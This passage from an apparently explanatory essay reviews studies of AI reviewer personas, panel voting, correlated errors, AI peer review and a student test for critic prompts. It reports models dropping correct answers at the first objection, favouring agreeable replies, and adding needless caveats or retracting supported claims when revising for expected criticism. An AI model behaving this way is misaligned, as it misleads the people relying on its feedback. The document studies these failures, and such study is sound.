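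The comparison is limited because Nemeth's experiments kept the arguments constant and measured their effect on the listener, so they don't show that role-played objections are less accurate. A student who wants a list of faults to check needs true objections, whether or not they are sincere. It is also unclear what would count as sincere dissent from a model. The closest equivalent is probably criticism the user did not ask for.

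Models may have an advantage over people as devil's advocates. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that people find it socially awkward to keep opposing their colleagues and often argue superficially for views they don't hold. It cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which a language model playing devil's advocate improved groups' risk predictions under some conditions.

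### How alike are one model's personas?

Even different models make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. To express how much the panel's votes were worth, Kohli used a formula that follows from the one for averages:

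effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the panel's nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other datasets, the best member was more accurate than the panel.

Changing the prompt adds less variety than changing the model. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. As a result, the 21 votes were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still outperformed each of its members, so a panel with correlated errors can be useful.

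Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, had one model, GPT-5.5 Chat, play a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert. The personas judged whether a piece of evidence supported a claim, read one another's arguments and voted. The pairwise correlations between their errors were 0.52, 0.65 and 0.86, with the highest between the advocate and the expert. By Kohli's formula, those three votes are worth about 1.3 independent votes.

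Better-written personas helped only a little. A new sceptic prompt raised accuracy by 5.8 percentage points in one test and 5.0 in a repeat, but the first gain was not statistically significant once Ji allowed for the seven alternatives tested. Of 120 test items, 49 stayed wrong under every set of prompts. The second round of debate rarely added new arguments. When the sceptic spoke first, the panel leaned towards "unsupported", and when the advocate did, it leaned the other way. That looks like a shift in severity, and it fits the result from Laddha and colleagues that no debate beat its strongest member. (Ji's panel scored between 8.5 points above and 4.4 points below a single judge, depending on the dataset, but the single judge was a different model, so the debate may not explain the gap.)

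More distinct roles can somewhat reduce the overlap in errors. In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026), models with various personas judged how similar stories were. The errors of the more distinctly written personas had a correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.46 for another set. The distinct personas were less accurate individually but gained more from voting, so the two panels reached similar accuracy, at 75.3% and 76.0%. Voting across both personas and models was 75.8% accurate, compared with 67.7% for the best individual. This is the best evidence here for a panel, though part of the gain probably came from mixing models.

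Reviews of whole papers show the same overlap. In Kim and colleagues' study of *Nature*-family papers, two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same point 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers, even though the AI reviewers were models from three different companies. Replacing one of two human reviewers with an AI hardly reduced the variety of criticisms. A student who asks one classmate and one chatbot may therefore hear a wider range of criticisms than one who asks a chatbot to play four people.

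### Panels with a harsh member

Planting faults in a document directly tests whether a panel finds more of them than a single critic. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, took six real applications to a British research funder and damaged copies in 42 ways, for example by removing the justification for a cost. GPT-OSS 20B reviewed the copies in a single pass, section by section, or as a "Council of Personas". The council's five members, including a Methodological Sceptic and a Tech Evangelist, wrote separate reviews and ranked one another's work anonymously, and then a chair combined the results.

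The council did no better than the single pass, although it cost much more to run. Reviewing the document section by section found significantly more of the faults, at least with this model. The chair's instructions to give less weight to anomalous comments may partly explain the council's result. If most real issues are each raised by only one reviewer, as they are among people, such a chair could discard the comments the panel was meant to add.

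Results were better in *ReviewerToo*, where the combined verdict beat every individual persona's, but the final agent also checked the reviewers' claims against the paper.

Letting personas read one another's reviews can spread harshness. *AgentReview* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), an early simulation, had GPT-4 play the reviewers, authors and area chairs for 523 conference papers. The prompt for a "malicious" reviewer described its style as "harsh, with a tendency towards negative bias" and its aim as rejection more than constructive criticism. A "benign" reviewer was meant to help authors but also to criticize technical flaws.

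Three ordinary reviewers gave an average final score of 5.1 out of 10, and three malicious ones gave 3.4. The malicious reviewers' scores fell by 0.17 points during discussion. When one malicious reviewer joined two ordinary ones, the ordinary reviewers' scores fell by 0.14 during discussion, whereas they rose by 0.06 in a panel without a malicious reviewer. Malicious reviewers also relied more on a generic complaint, lack of novelty, which made up 10.4% of their reasons for rejection and 3.7% of the benign reviewers'.

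The number of acceptances was fixed, so a reviewer who marked every paper down equally would not have changed any decisions. A panel with one malicious member agreed with the ordinary panel on only 63% of papers, but adding a "knowledgeable" reviewer also reduced agreement, to 68%, so much of the change may be noise. Jin and colleagues did not compare the simulated decisions with the conference's, so their results don't show which panel was more accurate.

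The spillover matters for prompts like LSE's, which asks for four reviewers in one reply, because the model writes each later review with the earlier ones in its context. Asking for each review in a separate conversation avoids this, though all four may still miss the same problems.

In *Modeling LLM Agent Reviewer Dynamics in Elo-Ranked Review System*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a panel improves when it keeps track of who reviews well. Gemini 2.5 Flash played six personas: an Expert, a strict and sceptical Critic, an Optimist, a consensus-seeking Harmonizer, a Bluffer who sounded confident after reading only part of the paper, and a Skimmer. Three of them reviewed each paper, read one another's reviews and could revise their own. An area chair, also played by Gemini, then decided on the paper and ranked the reviewers, adding 100 Elo points to the best reviewer's rating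 and taking 100 from the worst's.

Each version of the simulation covered 60 papers. The published rates correspond to the following numbers of correct decisions:

| Who could see the Elo ratings | Good papers accepted | Weak papers rejected | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 17 of 22 | 16 of 38 | 55% | 60% |
| The area chair | 19 of 22 | 21 of 38 | 67% | 71% |
| The area chair and the reviewers | 14 of 22 | 28 of 38 | 70% | 69% |

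Without ratings, the mixed panel was less accurate than rejecting every paper, which would have been correct about 63% of the time. Ratings helped the area chair decide which reviewers to trust, and the Expert received the highest ratings. When the reviewers could also see their ratings, the Critic regained some rating points, mostly by changing its tone, its confidence or which arguments it made rather than by writing a more substantial review. Accuracy rose a little further, but balanced accuracy did not, so the panel had mainly become stricter.

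The gain from 55% to 67% is a difference of seven papers, and the simulation never tested a persona on its own. It still suggests that the choice of personas matters more than their number. A panel that gives a Bluffer and an Expert equal votes may do worse than the Expert alone.

### Personas of real readers

Some writers want a range of perspectives instead of harsher criticism. In *Writer-Defined AI Personas for On-Demand Feedback Generation*, Benharrak, Zindulka and colleagues (2024) built a text editor where writers described their intended readers and GPT-3.5 commented on selected passages as those readers. Five people tried a first version and eleven tried a second, mostly on their own writing projects. One participant used a hardware expert persona to check the main text of an article and a writing editor persona to adapt its introduction for a broader audience.

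All sixteen participants found the feedback helpful, and twelve changed their texts because of it, but they also found it long, repetitive and often unspecific. Across 68 comments, the personas suggested adding examples 47 times, as one would expect from one model playing many readers. Little harshness came through even when a participant created a "mean" reviewer. The feedback stayed polite and even included a warning that the mean attitude might harm its own credibility. The six sample comments in the researchers' prompt may have encouraged this politeness, and newer models may follow such a role more closely.

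The study shows that personas can prompt a writer to consider an audience, which is useful even if the imitation is poor. It didn't check whether real readers would have made the same comments, or compare the personas with a plain request for feedback.

Another approach is to copy the traits of real reviewers. In *Generative Adversarial Reviews*, Bougie and Watanabe (2024) had a model compare each human review with reviews of other papers. They measured a reviewer's strictness as the share of comparisons in which that reviewer's review was the stricter one. Panels of three to six such personas predicted acceptance about as well as human reviewers. But the system also searched for related work and consulted past reviews, so it is unclear how much the personas contributed.

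### Eighty agents and one test

The strongest warning about panels comes from a search for software security flaws. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a campaign that used more than 80 AI agents on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The agents endorsed a supposed flaw in how the library handles encrypted messages, reasoning that an attacker could send altered messages and learn about the secret contents from differences in the software's responses. Some of the agents were assigned to refute such claims. Ten dedicated reviewers, including one running on a more capable model, unanimously judged the flaw to be real.

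The vulnerability did not exist. A separate agent that had not seen the earlier discussion compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two cases with a wrong key returned identical values, so an attacker would have seen no difference between them.

All the agents wrongly assumed that correctly formatted padding, the filler added before encryption, meant the software had recovered the real key. That is true for the original message, but an altered message with valid padding yields a wrong key. The wrong key then fails a later check, so the message looks just like one with invalid padding. Telling more agents to be sceptical did not help, because they reasoned from the same assumption. Ten personas that misread the flashcards abstract in the same way would agree with one another just as firmly.

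Agents can also agree to dismiss a real flaw. In another campaign, they did so unanimously because triggering the flaw seemed to require a 174-megabyte file. More votes had not corrected the mistake, but when Agarwal gave another agent the new task of looking for a smaller trigger, it found one of 4.8 kilobytes.

Using a different model family also helped. OpenAI's Codex checked 19 proposed fixes that Claude agents had approved and found errors in three. Agarwal worked alone, changed the method along the way and did not test its parts separately, so these cases show how a panel can fail but not how often.

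Unanimity in a panel of different models should raise confidence, so Agarwal goes too far for such panels in concluding that it should not do so by itself. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the panel overall. But if nine judges of that quality had been independent, their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong about one time in ten thousand instead of one in eleven.

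## What are the risks of acting on such feedback, and how can a user test it?

A false or inflated objection does little harm until someone changes the work to meet it. Suppose the student's abstract ends "Flashcards therefore improve exam marks", which claims too much, and a harsh persona says that forty people are far too few to support any conclusion. The student changes the ending to "Our data show no link between flashcards and marks". This is false, because the student's own figures include a six-point difference, and the abstract still doesn't mention self-selection. An accurate ending would be "Students who chose flashcards scored six points higher, but they may have been keener to begin with."

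People often fail to catch a model's mistakes. Orland (2026), in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking*, describes experiments in which 1,372 participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. They were judging AI answers, not criticism of their own work, and an author who knows the draft well may be harder to mislead.

### How expected criticism changes a claim

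The closest measurements of this kind of harm come from revisions that models made themselves. For *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had twelve models rewrite 77 paragraphs, drawn from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT, to hold up under peer review. Each model saw only the paragraph and a sentence on its place in the paper, and had no assigned persona. Another model then counted the sentences that limited or questioned a claim when nothing in the original paragraph supported doing so, and recorded what had happened to each original claim.

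In paragraphs analysing results, the authors' originals contained 0.04 unsupported qualifications per 100 words, compared with 0.08 in Claude Opus 5.5's rewrites, 0.47 in GPT-5.5's and 1.30 in GPT-6 Astra's. Across all the paragraphs, GPT-6 Astra also retracted 7.9% of the authors' claims, either by denying them or by saying that nobody had shown them. No other model retracted more than 1%.

The wording of the request strongly affected how many qualifications the models added. When the experimenters asked only for polishing, the models added no more qualifications than the authors had used. The number rose when the request mentioned peer review, and it was highest when the request was to address a reviewer's likely concerns. One prompt warned that reviewers were harsh, which is close to a critical persona, except that the expected reader is harsh instead of the model. This warning had an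 effect similar to or stronger than that of mentioning peer review alone. But a request for scientific accuracy that didn't mention reviewers also brought GPT-6 Astra to about 80% of its peer-review level, so expected criticism is only part of the explanation.

Another experiment more closely resembles revising after a harsh review. Acting as a peer reviewer, the model listed a paragraph's main weaknesses. It then revised the paragraph to address them, and repeated both steps for a total of three rounds. The table shows the share of the paragraph's original claims that the revised text retracted.

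| Model | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.8% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 18.3% | 19.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.3% | 17.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.2% | 4.6% |

In one paper, "this network has better stability properties" became "we therefore do not claim that the proposed formulation has better stability properties". By the third round, the paragraphs had grown to two or three times their original length. The instructions ruled out new experiments and analyses, so a model that accepted a criticism could only explain the claim or weaken it, much like a student with a deadline the next morning.

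A retraction can be right. GPT-6 Astra addressed a reviewer's likely concerns in a single rewrite, and two PhD students who read the full papers judged what it had done to 58 claims, most of which it appeared to have retracted. They agreed that it had changed 48 of them. Both called 28 of those changes warranted and 10 unnecessary. They approved of the change whenever both thought the original claim was overstated or contradicted by the results. "Flashcards therefore improve exam marks" is that kind of claim, so a student who revised this way could well end up with a more accurate abstract.

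The losses came from changes to claims that were already right. Both annotators found that four of the changed claims were fully supported as written and that all four changes were unnecessary. For example, one paper's readability scores confirmed that the summaries in the journal *eLife* simplified more, but GPT-6 Astra wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification". Nobody checked the self-review rounds against the full papers in this way, so the number of mistaken retractions in the table is unknown.

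Most of the added qualifications were redundant rather than wrong. Of the 60 they examined, both annotators judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. In a very small test, four other PhD students rated GPT-6 Astra's defensive paragraphs lower than its polished ones for ease of reading (5.05 versus 5.75 out of 7) and for how certain the authors seemed (3.38 versus 4.35 out of 5). They still answered every comprehension question correctly.

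By contrast, two AI reviewers, again without a persona, scored the defensive versions higher than the polished ones, by an average of 0.69 to 1.29 points out of 10, depending on which model had written them. When another model deleted only the unsupported qualifications, the overall score fell by an average of 0.82 points. Some of that drop may reflect lost content, since scores fell more where the deletions were longer. Even so, an author who keeps revising to satisfy an AI reviewer will probably add caveats that a careful human reader doesn't need.

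### Cautious wording can also cost points

Two other studies of AI peer review seem to contradict this, because their AI reviewers gave cautiously worded papers lower scores. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, once in confident language and once in hedged language, with instructions not to change the scientific content. In their example, a framework "preserving" the content of a paper became one "seeking to preserve" it. Six AI reviewers then scored each version separately, following ordinary conference instructions with no critical persona.

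The confident version won 1.3 to 7 times as often as the hedged one, depending on the reviewer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favored the confident version most, scoring it higher for 40% of the papers and the hedged version higher for 6%. With a pass mark of 4.5 out of 10, it would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the hedged one.

All six reviewers scored the hedged versions lower than the originals, but only two, GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3, scored the confident versions higher. However, the hedging edits were heavier. The hedged papers contained 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, up from 1.5 in the originals, while emphatic expressions rose only from 1.9 to 3.2 in the confident papers. "Seeking to preserve" is also a slightly weaker claim than "preserving", so a reviewer might have some reason to score it lower.

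*When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar penalty for caution but no reward for confidence. The study gave Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 cautious, neutral and bold versions of 100 ICLR 2025 papers. The cautious versions lost 0.52 points out of 10 with Gemini and 0.26 with GPT-5.1. The bold ones lost 0.10 and 0.24, so GPT-5.1 penalized boldness almost as much as caution. Together, these studies are better evidence that caution lowers scores than that boldness raises them, so an author who responded by making every claim bolder would be relying on the weaker finding.

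Reviewers may have rewarded caution in one study and penalised it in two because the studies involved different kinds of caution. Liao and colleagues mostly counted statements about what the results fail to establish, while the hedges in the other experiments were words such as "appears" and "may", spread through the text. Liao and colleagues also showed their AI reviewers a single paragraph and asked whether its claims matched the evidence in it, which favours narrow claims. No study has compared the two kinds of caution directly, so this remains a guess.

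An AI reviewer may score "Students chose their own group, so keener students may explain the gap" higher than "Flashcards may possibly be somewhat helpful". The first is also the better sentence, because it names the problem. But a student could change the score by rewording either sentence without learning anything new about flashcards, so a higher score from the same reviewer is poor evidence that a revision has improved the work. It is safer to compare the old and new versions of each claim with the results and check which one the results support.

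### Verdicts made to order

A user can get either a negative or a positive review of the same work with a one-sentence request. In *Consider the AI tear down* (2026), on Seth's Blog, the marketing writer Seth Godin recommends uploading an essay, a business plan or a CV to Claude and asking for a detailed negative review from a chosen critic, such as a disappointed venture capitalist or an examiner at a PhD defence. Godin calls the result "a parody of a person" in which the author might still find some truth. If the author keeps dwelling on the negativity, Godin suggests asking for glowing reviews instead.

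The post ends with two replies from Claude. In the first, Claude attacks the post as a "pseudo-profound productivity hack" that teaches people to feel better about ignoring criticism. In the second, it attacks the first reply for misreading the post and insists that the post never suggests ignoring criticism. Both replies are fluent and confident, and either could have persuaded someone who read it alone.

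The tone of the two replies doesn't show which of their claims are right, but the post is short enough to check them against. It tells readers to look for truth in the harsh review, so the first attack is overstated. It also invites them to be delighted by some one-star reviews and to switch to praise when the criticism hurts, so the second attack is too generous. The first attack's best point, that the post doesn't mention criticism from people who have read the work, is correct.

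Arguing with the critic isn't a good check either. Illingworth describes a report from UNESCO and University College London in which researchers pushed back on climate answers that 15 models had got right. All 15 gave up a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection. The harsh persona's complaint about self-selection may still be true even if it withdraws it when the student protests.

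Users can't tell from their own reactions which kind of feedback they need. In *Does AI encourage lax thinking …?* (*Computers in Human Behavior*, 2026), Hall and Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem of their own with one of three chatbots. One affirmed their views, one challenged them, and the third was a popular model with its default behaviour. People liked the affirming chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one wrote longer replies, developed their thoughts further and felt they had learned more. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the affirming one.

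A larger set of experiments suggests that people prefer agreement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total, in which an agreeable AI left participants surer that they were right and more willing to use it again.

This is a decent argument for seeking out disagreement, since people would probably choose too little of it on their own, but it's a weaker argument for trusting that disagreement. Hall and Hart measured how much people felt they had learned and how fully they wrote, not whether they made better decisions, and the conversations were about relationships, not drafts. If the student spent an hour thinking hard about a false objection, they could have the same feeling of having learned something.

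### When the draft is a plan for AI safety research

Bad feedback could have large consequences in AI safety research, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. A researcher who pursues a poor idea will usually get disappointing experimental results. But if a researcher drops a good idea because of a model's negative feedback, nobody runs the experiment, and the mistake may never be noticed.

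Models are still poor at judging which safety proposals are better. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs and compared their choices with experts' labels. The best model matched the experts on about 55 pairs (60%), against an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would match at least 55 pairs about 4% of the time. Since this was the best of several models, luck may have raised its score slightly.

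Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

The task was to choose between proposals, so it didn't test a harsh reviewer. To correct a wrong choice, a harsh reviewer would have to take enough extra points off the worse proposal to reverse the order, since taking the same number off both would change nothing. A critical persona might take more off one than the other, but a harsh tone gives no reason to expect that the worse proposal would lose more.

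An expert's choice can depend, for example, on whether a method that works on a small model is likely to work on a capable one, or whether a planned experiment could distinguish between two explanations. Telling a model to be ruthless doesn't give it the knowledge to judge these questions, and may instead produce objections that fit nearly any safety proposal, such as "this won't scale" or "the setting is artificial".

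Even a harsh reviewer with some discernment could lead a group to reject good ideas. If the reviewer from the earlier worked example, which objected to 90% of flawed work and 50% of sound work, assessed twenty proposals, of which five were good, it would object to 13 or 14 of the 15 weak ones and to two or three of the good ones. A group that treated each objection as a reason to stop would lose about half its good ideas, though it might accept that if it could afford only four projects.

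### A test with twenty abstracts

A user can test a reviewer persona by giving it work whose faults are already known. Liao and colleagues ran a similar test on the model they used to count qualifications. They planted unsupported qualifications in some texts and ordinary claims and limitations in others. The model flagged 97% of the first kind and 6% of the second, which gave them some reason to trust its counts.

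The student could start with ten short abstracts that a teacher considers sound, preferably unpublished ones that the model is unlikely to have seen in training. The student then plants one serious fault in a copy of each and records it. In one copy, participants might choose their own group instead of being assigned by coin toss. In another, the conclusion might cover all adults although the study tested only teenagers. The rest of each abstract should stay the same. The faults should vary, or the test will measure only how well the persona spots one kind, such as self-selection.

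The prompt might be: "You are a harsh reviewer of student research. List any serious faults in this abstract, and quote the sentence behind each or name the missing information. If there are none, say so." For the neutral and generous personas, the student replaces "harsh" with "fair" or "generous" and changes nothing else. Each review needs a new conversation with memory switched off, so the model can't compare the two copies.

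Running each persona three times on all twenty abstracts gives 180 reviews. Repetition matters because a model can score the same paper differently each time. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues repeated reviews of ten papers, scores out of 10 typically varied by about 0.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A one-point drop from a single neutral review to a single harsh one could be noise, especially with Gemini.

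Before counting, the student should ask a friend to shuffle the reviews and remove anything that gives the persona away. A persona gets a hit if it names the planted fault in at least two of its three reviews of the flawed copy. It gets a false alarm if it names the same fault at least twice in reviews of the sound original, where that fault doesn't exist. The results might look like this:

| Persona | Hits, of 10 | False alarms, of 10 | Balanced accuracy |
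|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 3 | 0 | 65% |
| Neutral | 6 | 1 | 75% |
| Harsh | 9 | 5 | 70% |

The harsh persona has the most hits, but its false alarms put it slightly behind the neutral one, with a d′ of about 1.3 against 1.5. (The formula breaks down for the generous persona because it had no false alarms, so balanced accuracy is more practical for a test this small.)

The neutral persona beat the harsh one by only five percentage points of balanced accuracy, which is the equivalent of one verdict on one abstract.

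Even the larger differences could be luck. Suppose the harsh persona caught all six faults that the neutral one caught, and three more. If the two were equally good at catching faults, each of those three disagreements would be a coin toss, and all three would favour the same persona a quarter of the time (2 × ½ × ½ × ½). If the harsh persona also repeated the neutral one's single false alarm, the two would disagree on four of the sound abstracts, and all four disagreements would go the same way by chance 12.5% of the time. It takes six disagreements, all in the same direction, to bring that chance down to about 3%.

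The separate rates are just as uncertain. Nine hits out of ten are compatible with a true hit rate of about 56% to nearly 100%, and five false alarms out of ten with a true false-alarm rate of about 19% to 81%. If the personas' mistakes were unrelated, the student would need about 270 pairs for a five-point gap in balanced accuracy to be twice its typical error. Rerunning the same ten pairs doesn't solve this, because it shows only how the persona behaves on those abstracts.

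Ten pairs can still identify a very bad reviewer. If a persona reports the fault in all ten sound abstracts, which don't contain it, its true false-alarm rate is probably at least 69%, and the student can stop using that prompt.

The personas will also raise objections that nobody planted, and the student has to check by hand whether each one is true of the text and whether it would change the conclusion. Suppose the neutral persona raises 15 of these objections to the ten abstracts the teacher judged sound, of which 2 are false, 7 are true but minor and 6 are true and serious. The harsh persona raises 40, of which 12 are false, 20 are true but minor and 8 are true and serious. The abstracts were evidently less sound than the teacher thought. But only two of the harsh persona's 25 extra objections are true and serious, so the student would have to check 23 others to find them.

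The same two questions apply when the student reviews the real flashcards abstract. If an objection passes both, the smallest change that answers it is usually the safest, because it leaves the supported claims alone. The objection about self-selection requires a new final sentence, but the six-point difference should stay in the abstract.

The counts apply only to the kinds of fault the student planted and to the model and wording the student tested, so a new version of the chatbot needs a new test.
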